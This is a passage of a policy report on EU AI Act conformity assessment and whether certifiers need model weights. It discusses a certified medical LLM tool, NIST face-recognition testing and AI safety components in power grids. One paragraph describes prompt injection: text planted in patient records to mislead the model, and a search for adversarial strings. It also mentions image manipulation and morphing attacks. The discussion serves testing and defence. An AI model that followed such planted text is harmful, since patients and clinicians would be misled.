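None of this requires the component's source code, let alone a model's weights. The manufacturer treats the component as a closed box that may fail, and designs the rest of the device to limit the damage. Prof. Valmed does this with its closed library, its references to sources and a safety mechanism that declines some questions. According to *Prof. Valmed after the CE mark*, an article by its competitor iatroX, the instructions for use also restrict the tool to people with medical training, who must not base a decision on it alone.

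Certifiers have accepted closed components on these terms for years, which is a good argument against requiring the weights. But a language model is harder to control in this way than an operating system, whose known faults the supplier can list and correct one by one. No one can list all of a language model's wrong answers, because a slight change in the question may produce a new one. It is also hard to guarantee that the model will answer only from the passages supplied, even though that requirement is easy to specify.

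Recording the version is also harder when the supplier runs the model on its own servers. OpenAI sells access to dated versions, so a manufacturer can keep using the one it tested until OpenAI withdraws it. The manufacturer then has to test a successor and may need the notified body's approval for the change.

### What independent tests found

Three research groups have tested Prof. Valmed on medical questions. Inojosa, Ramezanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Education Research*, used exam questions on multiple sclerosis from two master's programmes. Kirschner and colleagues used questions based on American neurology guidelines, and half of the questions were about specific cases. Kremer, Langballe and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology*, gave it descriptions of patients, many with rare rheumatic diseases, and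 asked for a diagnosis.

| Study | Questions | Prof. Valmed | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inojosa and colleagues | 53 multiple-choice | 42 correct, 4 wrong, 7 unanswered | GPT-4o: 43 correct |
| Kirschner and colleagues | 130 on neurology | 76.2% correct, 14.6% inaccurate, 6.9% wrong, 2.3% refused | Of 16, 8 did significantly worse than Prof. Valmed and 1 significantly better |
| Kremer and colleagues | 60 patient descriptions | Correct diagnosis ranked first in 23.3% | ChatGPT-5 Thinking: 26.7%; OpenEvidence: 35.0% |

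Prof. Valmed's published accuracy of 91.3% in the multiple sclerosis study excludes the seven questions it left unanswered. It answered 79% of all 53 questions correctly, slightly fewer than GPT-4o at 81%. But for a doctor, no answer is usually safer than a wrong one. On a separate set of open questions, the reviewers judged none of Prof. Valmed's answers clearly wrong, compared with 14.3% of GPT-4o's.

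The rheumatology result is less favourable. Kremer's group had used the same 60 patient descriptions in an earlier study, in which ChatGPT-4o ranked the correct diagnosis first in 40% of cases. If Prof. Valmed runs on GPT-4o, as STAT reported, the certified device did worse than a general chatbot with the same model. The tests took place at different times, so the comparison is only rough. The retrieval step may explain the difference, because Prof. Valmed often cited sources that seemed unrelated to the case, many of them drug information sheets. Irrelevant sources would also weaken one of the device's main protections, since a doctor can't use them to check an answer.

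Kirschner and colleagues asked each question four times, and the rating changed between repetitions for 17 of the 130. The tool refused three questions, all about diagnosing brain death, perhaps because its makers had deliberately blocked the subject. The test questions had already appeared in print, so the underlying model may have been trained on them.

All three studies measured answers rather than patient outcomes, which is common for medical AI. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a scholarly article on the language used about AI, cites a review of 903 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by August 2024. According to the article, 24% of the devices had no clinical performance study, and only 2% of the investigations were randomised trials.

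### What the weights would have added

A certifier would want to know whether GPT-4 answers from the retrieved passages or from what it learned in training. With the weights, the certifier could trace which parts of the input influenced an answer. But a simpler test needs only a copy of the library. Suppose a guideline recommends 20 mg of a drug. The tester changes this to 30 mg in the copy and asks the system for the dose. If it answers 30 mg, it is following the document, and if it answers 20 mg, it is probably relying on its training. The tester can also delete the passage and see whether the system reports that it has no source. Repeating this for several hundred passages would show how often the system fails to follow the instruction to use only the library.

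Bias is harder to find if the tester doesn't know what to look for. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues described earlier, some medical models gave Asian patients low doses. A tester who suspects this can ask the same question twice and change only the patient's ethnicity. Tools that examine the model's internal activity might give a lead to a tester who doesn't suspect it, although they had mixed results in that experiment.

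The weights could be more useful for testing resistance to manipulation. Prof. Valmed can use information from patient records, according to *Certified AI supports physicians in diagnosis and treatment* (2026), a press release from T-Systems, which is bringing the product to hospitals. If a record contained a letter with text designed to mislead the model, the model might follow that text as an instruction. A certifier with the weights can search systematically for short strings of text that have this effect, much as it can search for changes to a photograph that fool a face-recognition system. Without the weights, the certifier has to try known tricks and may miss others.

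Access to the weights would also let someone check that the model in use is the one the makers tested. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the makers can instead ask it a fixed set of questions every week and investigate if the answers change. This would catch many changes that matter to patients, but it wouldn't prove that the model is the same.

Inspecting GPT-4's weights can't establish whether the device benefits patients, because that depends on the library, the search, and what doctors do with the answers. A doctor may overlook a good answer or trust a bad one because it comes with a reference. To measure the benefit, the makers would have to compare doctors who use the complete device with doctors who don't, ideally in a randomised trial.

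The use of patient records needs separate testing. In March 2026, iatroX reported that Prof. Valmed's terms of use ruled out patient-specific recommendations. By August, T-Systems was describing recommendations based on a patient's age, gender, medical history and other clinical information. The terms may have been worded cautiously, or the product may have changed. If the product changed, tests on general medical questions provide little evidence of whether it picks out the right facts from a long patient record. A significant change would also need the notified body's approval under the Medical Devices Regulation.

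### What changes on 2 August 2028

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will then apply to new medical devices in addition to the existing rules. MDCG (2025), the member states' coordination group for medical devices (no relation to the notified body MDC), published non-binding guidance on this, MDCG 2025-6, with the AI Board. Under the guidance, an AI device is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, which includes everything in class IIa or above. The AI Act doesn't change a device's medical risk class.

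Manufacturers won't need two assessments, and can add the AI Act's requirements to their existing quality management system and technical file. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a consultancy's guide published after the 2026 amendment, gives the same advice. The AI Act also requires some things that device law doesn't state explicitly, such as automatic logs, checks for bias in the data and attention to fundamental rights.

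For a product like Prof. Valmed, the rules on data may cause more trouble than those on weights. A notified body will have a right to examine training data where relevant and necessary, but the makers don't have GPT-4's training data. They could argue that they trained nothing themselves, and that Article 10 applies only to testing data when a provider develops a system without "techniques involving the training of AI models". This argument seems weak, because the system depends on a trained model even if another company trained it. But a notified body could hardly expect a small company to document the billions of pages used to train GPT-4, so the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems need to settle the question.

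The notified body will also gain the right to see the model as a last resort, but it can't use this right to investigate clinical benefit, which device law covers. The makers of Prof. Valmed would have to get access from OpenAI, which will have some duty to help them under their written agreement.

Prof. Valmed may not face these rules immediately, because a product on sale before the start date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Replacing GPT-4 with a newer model would probably count as such a change, so the exemption gives manufacturers a reason to keep an old language model. Kirschner and colleagues already see a risk that certified products will fall behind uncertified ones because each major update may require a new assessment.

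### Whether the notified bodies will be ready

Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, doubts that its members can be ready in time. It expects that they may need a new designation under the AI Act, and that the designation procedure can't begin until the EU and the member states adopt the necessary rules, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the products. A device whose assessment took as long as Prof. Valmed's would have to start it by February 2027 to finish by August 2028.

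Bodies that already certify medical devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation. One that applies on the last day would have about six months before the new duties begin. Because of the interim arrangement for these bodies, the deadline need not stop assessments. But Team-NB also warns that the late standards will make each assessment more complex, and expects bottlenecks. A notified body under that pressure would have little time to learn how to examine a model's weights, even if it had the right to see them.

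### The proposal to move medical devices out of the procedure

In December 2025, the Commission proposed a revision of the medical device laws, COM(2025) 1023, that would move them from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. The 2026 amendment made this move for machinery but not for medical devices. Team-NB confirms that devices remain in Section A and that the AI Act's requirements apply to them directly. The Parliament and the Council could still move medical devices to Section B through the Commission's proposal, which is a separate bill, but that would reverse the choice they made this year.

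In Section B, medical devices would no longer be subject to the AI Act's assessment procedure, and notified bodies would lose the explicit right to see a model. The requirements themselves would remain, because according to Team-NB, legislators would have transferred them into the general safety and performance requirements of device law. That law also lets a notified body demand further tests and evidence. The body could therefore still ask a manufacturer to analyze the weights and report the results, but it could no longer cite a provision that mentions trained models.

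Supporters of the move argue that device law already requires risk management, clinical evidence and monitoring after sale, and that a second law with its own designation procedure would add delay without making devices safer. Team-NB's concerns about the timetable support part of this argument. But MDCG points out that device law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. If the move took effect before device law was amended, a manufacturer might have no clear duty, beyond the general rules on clinical data, to check whether its training data represent the patients its device is meant for.

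The loss of access would matter little for Prof. Valmed, whose makers don't have the weights. It would matter more for a company that trains its own model to find tumours on scans. Such a company has the weights and the training data, and its model is vulnerable to image manipulation that a certifier can search for most effectively with access to the weights. For that kind of device, the right to see the model is worth keeping. The Commission's new power to exempt products from individual AI Act requirements is a more limited way to reduce duplication.

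## Facial recognition tested without the weights

Biometrics is the only area of Annex III in which the AI Act can require a provider to use a notified body. Outsiders have tested commercial biometric products for years without examining the weights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, runs the largest such testing programme. It tests developers' software on photographs the developers have never seen and publishes the error rates.

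### When a notified body is compulsory

Point 1 of Annex III covers systems that identify people at a distance, categorise them by sensitive characteristics, or infer their emotions. It excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone.

Article 43(1) lets the provider of a point 1 system choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications. According to the European Commission's text of the article, the provider must use a notified body if:

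- no harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available;
- a standard exists, but the provider has applied none or only part of it;
- common specifications exist in place of missing standards, but the provider has not applied them;
- a standard has been published with a restriction, in which case the obligation covers only the restricted part.

EN 18286, the only harmonised standard so far, covers the provider's quality management but not the system itself. Every provider of a point 1 system therefore currently has to use a notified body.

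Once the other standards are in force, a provider that applies most of them but uses its own method of keeping logs will still need a notified body. Providers will therefore have a strong incentive to follow the standards in full, and the tests prescribed by the accuracy standard will matter a great deal. Delays to the standards inconvenience providers but also lead to more outside scrutiny.

### Systems for the police and for migration authorities

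A provider can normally pick any notified body. If the system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. For national authorities, this will be a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. Zenner (2024), in an overview of member states' duties under the Act, notes that they must make sure this authority can act as a notified body, but that the Act sets no specific deadline for doing so. (The AI Office is responsible for some systems built on a company's own general-purpose model.)

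A public authority does not risk losing customers when it asks for a model's weights. However, data protection authorities mostly investigate how organisations handle personal data, and measuring the accuracy of face recognition takes different skills and a large collection of photographs.

The authority is also involved only where Annex VII applies. As Article 43(1) is worded, a provider that has applied all the standards can do its own assessment of a police system.

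### How NIST runs its tests

A face-recognition program finds the face in a photograph and turns it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. It then compares two templates and calculates a similarity score. Developers regard their methods for all these steps as valuable secrets, and NIST designed its evaluation to protect them.

The developer writes its software to accept NIST's inputs and return outputs in NIST's format, then submits it in compiled form, which a computer can run but a person can't easily read. The submission includes the weights because the software can't work without them. NIST runs the software on photographs and records the scores, without studying how it produced them. In effect, NIST has a copy of the model but only black-box access to it. This suits developers who trust a government laboratory, but they might be less willing to give the same file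 to a commercial certifier.

NIST runs the software on its own computers, so a developer can't secretly substitute better answers. The photographs come from sources such as visa applications, border crossings and police records, and developers never receive them. The main collection in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) contained 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. Participation is free and open to developers worldwide. Developers must show high accuracy in comparing pairs of photographs before they can enter the test of database searches (NIST, 2019).

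*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by the scientist who leads NIST's benchmarks, states that they measure performance and are neither certification nor procurement. The benchmarks have no pass or fail result, and buyers decide which error rates they can accept.

### Two kinds of error and the threshold between them

A system reports a match when the similarity score reaches a threshold that its owner sets. It can make two kinds of error, whose names depend on whether it compares two photographs or searches a database.

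| Error | Comparing two photographs | Searching a database |
|---|---|---|
| Matching two different people | False match rate | False positive identification rate: the share of searches for people not in the database that return someone anyway |
| Failing to match the same person | False non-match rate | False negative identification rate: the share of searches for people in the database that don't return them |

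Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses. Thresholds can't be compared between products, because each developer uses its own scale. In one of Grother's examples, two recent algorithms confidently matched photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, but one gave a score of 6,804 and the other 0.41. A certifier therefore can't interpret a threshold of 0.4 in a provider's file unless the file also gives the error rates measured at that threshold.

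Even a tiny false match rate can cause many false alerts. Suppose the police compare everyone entering a stadium with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and the false match rate is one in a million. Each visitor goes through 10,000 comparisons, so the chance of at least one false match is about 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1%. With 50,000 visitors, the system produces about 500 false alerts. If 20 people on the watchlist are in the crowd and the system finds 18 of them, 18 of about 518 alerts, or 3.5%, are correct.

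The police could raise the threshold until the false match rate is one in 100 million, which would leave about five false alerts. But the system might then find only 15 of the 20 people. Whether that is better depends on how dangerous those people are and on what happens to someone the system flags by mistake, which inspecting the weights cannot show.

The calculation assumes that the system compares each face separately with every entry on the list. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* points out that some products instead adjust a score according to the other faces in the database, or use an index to avoid most of the comparisons. In some of these products, false alerts hardly increase as the database grows. A certifier therefore can't reliably predict how a product will perform in searches from its results on pairs of photographs, and has to test searching separately.

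### How accurate the systems are now

The best algorithms rarely fail on good photographs. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that NEC's software missed 0.15% of people who were in the database, at a false positive rate of one in 1,000. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the latest round of the same test. Lower-ranked products also do well. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes an algorithm that ranked 112th of more than 350 on border photographs and missed about 1.1% of matching pairs, at a false match rate of one in a million.

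For his June 2026 presentation, Grother added his own portrait from 2004 to a database of 12 million other people and had ten algorithms search for him using later photographs. They found him even in a full profile view. He concludes that a search will always succeed if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality is reasonable. He lists exceptions, including twins and covered faces.

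The condition about age matters most for young people. A Clearview AI algorithm from February 2024 missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photographs were ten years old and showed them as young teenagers. Some other algorithms did much better.

### Differences between groups

To compare groups, NIST runs 858,000 photographs against a database of about 350,000 adults. It sorts people by sex and, because it has no data on ethnicity, by region of birth (East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe). For each algorithm, it sets the threshold so that one in 500 searches for Eastern European women who are not in the database returns a false match. It then applies this threshold to everyone.

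One algorithm's false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, so about two in five searches returned the wrong person. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. A buyer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss this difference.

Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the database, which contained about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, so there were more chances of a false match. Dividing 200 by 3.4 leaves a roughly 60-fold difference per comparison, which comes from the algorithm.

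An invented example from NIST shows how the two effects combine. A database contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is one in 100,000 between women and one in ten million between men, and the system never confuses a woman with a man. Although the database contains four times as many men, a search for a woman who isn't in it has about a 20% chance of a false match (20,000 ÷ 100,000), compared with 0.8% for a man (80,000 ÷ 10 million).

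Age can widen the gap further. At a single threshold, one algorithm wrongly matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

Critics writing for Tech Policy Press faulted NIST for using images too good to represent real conditions. NIST accepts that it can't reproduce every kind of bad picture, but replies that false matches vary widely between groups even in good portraits. It attributes this to developers who train on data with too little variety and don't train their algorithms to equalise false matches. Missed matches have more to do with photography, since a camera may underexpose dark skin or show a tall person's face at an angle.

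The practical consequences depend on how people use the results. Many police searches set no minimum similarity score and always return a fixed number of candidates, so every search for someone who isn't in the database produces false leads that an officer has to rule out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests that followed a mistaken match in the United States by March 2026.

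### The British tests of police systems

A police force needs to know how its own system performs at its own settings. In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, reported its tests of the live system used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. At a threshold of 0.6, the system found 89% of the people on the watchlist who walked past the camera. With a watchlist of 10,000, it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. The NPL found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that setting, but there were so few false alerts that the test could have missed a moderate difference. At lower thresholds, the system wrongly flagged Black people more often.

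In December 2025, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published the NPL's tests of a different system, which searches the photographs in the Police National Database. The differences between groups were much larger. At one of the lower settings, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

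The Home Office said that it took the findings seriously and had bought a new algorithm, which had shown no statistically significant bias in independent tests. It planned to test the new algorithm in early 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, asked for urgent clarification. The Guardian then reported that police leaders had known about the bias since 2024. They had raised the threshold to reduce it, but lowered the threshold again after forces complained about losing leads. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

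The NPL found and measured this fault without interpreting the weights, and the results gave the Home Office enough reason to replace the algorithm. Examining the model more closely would not have prevented the police from lowering the threshold. The AI Act doesn't apply in the UK, but an EU certifier faces the same problem, because a certificate based on tests at one threshold is weak evidence of how the system performs at another. The provider should state the permitted range of thresholds in the instructions for use, which the Act requires deployers to follow.

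### What testing from outside leaves open

The main obstacle to testing accuracy and group differences is getting enough photographs, rather than access to the model. To observe about ten false matches at a rate of one in a million, a tester needs ten million pairs of different people. About 4,500 people yield that many pairs, but each group needs its own 4,500 because false match rates differ so much between groups. Each person appears in thousands of pairs, so the result is less certain than it would be with ten million independent pairs. NIST can use government records, but a European notified body would need a legal basis for collecting and storing so many photographs. If it used the same collection for every test, it would also have to keep it away from developers.

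A good test result doesn't show where the training data came from. Clearview AI's algorithms appear in NIST's results, yet the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €30.5 million in 2024 for illegally building a database of photographs from the internet. To check the AI Act's data requirements, a certifier has to examine the data and the provider's records, and Annex VII lets it do so before it asks for the weights.

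Testing can narrow down the cause of an error without fully explaining it. NIST found large differences in false matches even with good photographs, so it could rule out bad photography as the main explanation. But NIST can't tell from the scores whether a developer had too few photographs of West African women or had enough but trained the model badly. The training data would help a certifier answer this, and the weights probably wouldn't add much.

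Local conditions are another gap. Grother describes a "capture envelope", the range of angles, lighting and resolution within which an algorithm works as expected. Outside it, an algorithm may produce false matches as well as misses. A face only 32 pixels wide and 24 high can receive a high similarity score against a stranger, and turning the head can increase both kinds of error. A system that did well on visa portraits may therefore raise false alarms when a camera films people from far away. NIST recommends testing the installed system by running a large number of searches offline, and setting the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate. A certifier can do this without the weights but needs the deployer's help.

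Updates also limit how long a result remains useful. Each NIST result applies to a prototype that a developer submitted on a particular date, and that prototype may differ from the product on sale. Accuracy has generally improved over the years, so Grother worries more about customers who keep old algorithms than about those who update. But a new version can reduce the overall error rate and still do worse on one group, so a certifier should repeat the group comparisons after each significant update.

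The best reason to ask for the weights is still to test resistance to deliberate attack. NIST's accuracy tests use ordinary photographs and do not search for small changes to a picture that would cause a false match. NIST tests some attacks separately, such as morphing, in which someone blends two faces into one passport photograph that both people can use. According to Grother, software that looks for morphs in a single image can work well on morphs made with the same programs as its training examples, but not on morphs made with unfamiliar programs. The same could happen with other defences, so passing a test of known attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. With the weights, a certifier could search for new attacks designed for that model.

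### DEKRA's accreditation and the missing designations

In March 2026, the German testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it to assess AI biometric systems under the AI Act. The accreditation, which DEKRA described as a first, covers remote biometric systems, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Two weeks later, the British certification company BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation from the same council for the same kinds of system.

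DEKRA's announcement describes the company as "authorized" to carry out these assessments, but accreditation alone doesn't make a company a notified body. An accreditation body checks whether a certifier is competent and impartial enough for a type of work. The notifying authority of the member state where the certifier is established decides separately whether to designate it as a notified body. This authority checks the certifier against the AI Act's requirements, including independence and professional competence, and then notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, and two months otherwise. The certifier may issue certificates under Annex VII only after that period has passed without an objection.

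Accreditation makes designation faster, but a member state can't designate a body until it has a notifying authority. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview of national authorities, only nine of the 27 member states had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority by 17 June 2026, and six had designated neither. The Netherlands had only a draft law, published in April, that would give both roles to ten existing authorities, so a Dutch accreditation could not yet lead to a Dutch designation.

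Neither company's announcement mentions a designation. The Commission's official public database, NANDO, lists each notified body and what it may assess. A provider should check it before paying for an assessment, because certifiers also sell voluntary ones. Singal (2026) reported in October, in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, that BSI had launched an assurance scheme that covers high-risk biometrics. Such an assessment may help a provider find faults early, but it doesn't replace the certificate that Article 43(1) requires when the provider can't assess its own system.

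## Safety software for power and water, assessed by its own maker

Point 2 of Annex III makes AI high-risk when it serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider assesses these systems itself, even where no harmonised standards exist. The maker of software that closes a water utility's valve before a pipe bursts therefore does not need a notified body, though the maker of face-recognition software for surveillance currently does.

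In recital 125 of the Act, the legislators argue that third-party assessment outside regulated products should start small, because professional certifiers had experience with product safety but other AI systems carry different risks. This argument is fair for exam scoring or hiring, though it is weaker for a valve, because certifiers have tested valves for decades.

### What counts as a safety component

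Under the 2026 amendment, a component qualifies as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, which the Act calls a safety function, or if its failure would endanger them, whatever its purpose. The copy published by the Future of Life Institute also contains two new paragraphs of Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency, convenience and the like. Paragraph 1b overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

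Suppose a waterworks uses one system to read pressure sensors and close a valve when a main is about to burst. Its purpose is safety, so it is high-risk. A second system saves energy by running the pumps when electricity is cheap, and whether it is high-risk can depend on the equipment around it. If a mechanical relief valve limits the pressure whatever the pumps do, and the reservoirs hold enough water for a day, a bad schedule only wastes money. Without those protections, a bad schedule could burst a main or leave a hospital without water, and paragraph 1b would make the scheduler high-risk too.

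The amendment is less clear about property. Suppose an optimiser's failure could destroy a transformer but hurt nobody. The definition mentions danger to property, but paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety, so the provider could argue that the exclusion in 1a still applies.

### The Commission's draft examples

The main guide to these distinctions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The guidelines won't be binding, but authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

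The draft covers only systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting dangerous conditions, preventing or limiting damage, or supervising another safety system. It excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production and tools used only for cybersecurity.

| Sector | High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load |
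| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights; recognising heavy objects on vulnerable bridges | Traffic analysis that doesn't itself change any signals |
| Water | Pressure sensing; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
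| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning the control room of a likely outage |

The electricity examples are hard to tell apart. A program that spots anomalies and helps staff decide on a shutdown is high-risk, but one that warns the same staff of an outage so that they can switch loads is not. The draft also excludes a program that forecasts grid imbalances, on the ground that it has no direct link to harm, though it states that the program's errors could affect grid stability and disrupt supply. Paragraph 1b of the amendment's final text, adopted two months later, does not require a direct link. A provider could reply, perhaps correctly, that an error would rarely endanger anyone because operators hold reserves for bad forecasts. The classification would then depend on those reserves, and the provider should have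 to show that they are large enough.

The draft also limits coverage to systems whose operator is a "critical entity", meaning one that a member state has identified as such under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* points out that the same system isn't covered at a utility without that status. Providers may not know whether their system is covered, because operators don't have to disclose their status. The Commission suggests that providers comply anyway, or that operators demand compliance in their contracts without saying why.

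### Annex VI step by step

Annex VI, headed *Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, has four short points. The first only defines the procedure as the other three.

Under point 2, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. The provider of a power-grid model might check that it has a rule on who approves retrained versions, and that someone with that authority approved the latest one. The harmonised standard EN 18286 covers this part of the assessment.

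Under point 3, the provider examines its technical documentation to decide whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. No harmonised standard covers these requirements yet, so the provider must itself define adequate robustness, for example, and then judge whether the system meets that definition.

Under point 4, the provider verifies that the design and development process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with the documentation. If the documentation describes tests of the model on recorded power failures, the records of those tests must exist. If it commits the provider to a monthly review of false alarms, someone must be assigned to do it.

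The provider's duty to run the model comes from Article 9, not from any of these points. Article 9 requires tests before sale against metrics and thresholds that the provider has already set. Annex VI also allows the same person to write the file and check it. A careful company would separate the two roles, but another could comply by asking the development team to review its own work.

The provider then signs the declaration of conformity and keeps the file for ten years. It registers an infrastructure system with the national authorities because the public EU database doesn't cover point 2. VDE explains that a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance. Scheduled retraining could fall under that exception. Operators often keep infrastructure equipment for decades, so the exemption for systems in use before December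 2027 may leave many models unassessed for a long time.

Notified bodies will assess some safety valves under the Pressure Equipment Directive, one of the product laws in Section A of Annex I. The directive puts most safety accessories in its highest category, which requires a notified body, and the product route takes precedence over Annex III. But the directive excludes water supply networks, so an AI-controlled safety valve in a gas pressure-reduction station may get an outside assessment while a similar valve on a water main does not.

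### A model that disconnects part of a grid

The European grid runs at a frequency of 50 Hz. When a large power station fails, consumption exceeds generation and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, other power stations disconnect to avoid damage, and a whole region can lose power. To prevent this, automatic relays in continental Europe start cutting off some customers at 49 Hz.

Conventional relays cut a fixed set of lines. Suppose a region must shed 300 megawatts (MW), and its plan lists three lines that each draw 100 MW on a winter evening. On a sunny afternoon, the first still draws 100 MW, the second draws 40 MW, and the third sends 20 MW of solar power back to the grid. Cutting all three relieves the grid by only 100 + 40 − 20 = 120 MW. A model that estimates the flow on every line could choose a set that comes closer to 300 MW.

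This example is invented. The best-known public trials of grid control by trained models are simulations. For example, the French grid operator RTE has run competitions since 2019 in which AI agents try to keep a virtual network running.

The model would have a safety function, since its purpose is to stop a collapse. The provider might still argue that it is not a safety component, because the European Commission's draft takes account of backup systems. The old relays could remain in place, set to a slightly lower frequency, and act if the model did nothing. But they would not help if the model cut off a hospital while the frequency was normal, and paragraph 1b covers false disconnections as well as missed ones.

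In the provider's file, four entries would be difficult:

- **Data.** Real emergencies are rare, so most training examples would come from a simulator. The file has to explain the simulator's assumptions and compare its results with recorded disturbances.
- **Accuracy.** A single figure would hide the difference between missed and false disconnections, so the file needs both rates, along with the amount of load the model sheds compared with the amount required.
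- **Human oversight.** The model has to act in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to approve. Oversight can only mean limits that staff set beforehand, a switch that returns control to the old relays, and logs for reviewing each event.
- **Robustness.** The file has to say what the model does when a sensor fails or keeps sending an old reading.

### What tests and the weights could show

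The safest way to test the model on a real grid is to let it make decisions without connecting it to the circuit breakers. Suppose the operator will accept one false disconnection per substation every ten years. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in 30 years of operation at one substation would be about 5%, so 30 years without one would support, at 95% confidence, the claim that the true rate is lower. Running the model at 100 substations gives 30 years of combined operation in less than four months.

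That calculation wrongly treats the substations as independent. They run the same model in the same weather, and results from one summer provide little evidence of how the model will perform in winter. There may also be no emergency in those months, so the provider needs simulations to measure missed disconnections. Running the simulator ten thousand times would reveal many faults in the model, but it wouldn't show whether the simulator itself is wrong.

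Access to the weights could add something that tests can't, which is a proof covering every input in a given range. Suppose the model were a single formula:

score = 3 × (drop below 50 Hz) + 2 × (fall in Hz per second)

The model disconnects lines when the score exceeds 1. If the operator defines normal operation as a frequency drop of at most 0.2 Hz, at no more than 0.1 Hz per second, the score can't exceed 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the model will never disconnect a line in normal operation. Sampling could not establish this as firmly, however many cases were tested.

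For a neural network, a program does the same calculation layer by layer, working out the highest and lowest values each part can take. These estimates become looser with every layer, so the program sometimes fails to confirm something that is true, and it can't handle very large networks. A grid model might have a few dozen inputs and a modest number of weights, which would make it a much better candidate for such a proof than a language model or even a face-recognition system. The provider can run the program itself and put the result in the file, but an outsider would need the weights to repeat the calculation.

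The provider can prevent false disconnections more simply by adding a few lines of ordinary code that block every disconnection unless the measured frequency is below 49 Hz. An assessor can check that code in an afternoon. A false disconnection at normal frequency would then require a faulty meter or a fault in the code, whatever the weights contain. The assessor would still need to check whether the model picks the right power lines to disconnect in an emergency, which simulations can measure fairly well. With this block in place, I expect few assessors would need the weights.

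### Who could demand access

Before the sale, only the customer can demand anything. Grid operators buy few such systems and pay a lot for each, so they can insist that the contract require tests, records or an inspection of the model.

The operator can also become the provider, for example by buying a forecasting program and adapting it to disconnect power lines. It then takes over the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment under Annex VI. Under the amended Article 25, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, the original maker must hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The maker is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, and cautious suppliers will probably say so in every contract.

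After the sale, a national market surveillance authority can use the powers described earlier, but the AI Office's exclusive powers don't cover infrastructure systems.

### Whether more copies make infrastructure less secure

Anyone who stole an assessor's copy of a grid model could use the weights to calculate which false sensor readings would trigger a disconnection or hide a real emergency. They could try those readings on every operator that uses the model. An assessor who held models from several suppliers would be an especially attractive target. On this view, internal control has a security advantage because no outside assessor receives a copy.

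The opposing argument is that the operator has to use the component for years, and if it can't inspect the model, it depends on the supplier to notice faults, repair them and report honestly what an update has changed. The supplier may go bankrupt or be attacked. In 2020, attackers inserted malicious code into updates from the American software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed them.

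Keeping the weights secret also offers limited protection, because someone who steals a relay from a substation may be able to extract the model from it, and attackers may not need the model at all. In December 2015, intruders in Ukraine used the power companies' own control systems to open circuit breakers, and about 225,000 customers lost electricity. An operator should therefore make sure that the grid could withstand an attack by someone who knows the weights. The limits of secrecy still don't justify unnecessary copies, since a supervised inspection gives the operator most of the benefit of having one.

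### What NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act add

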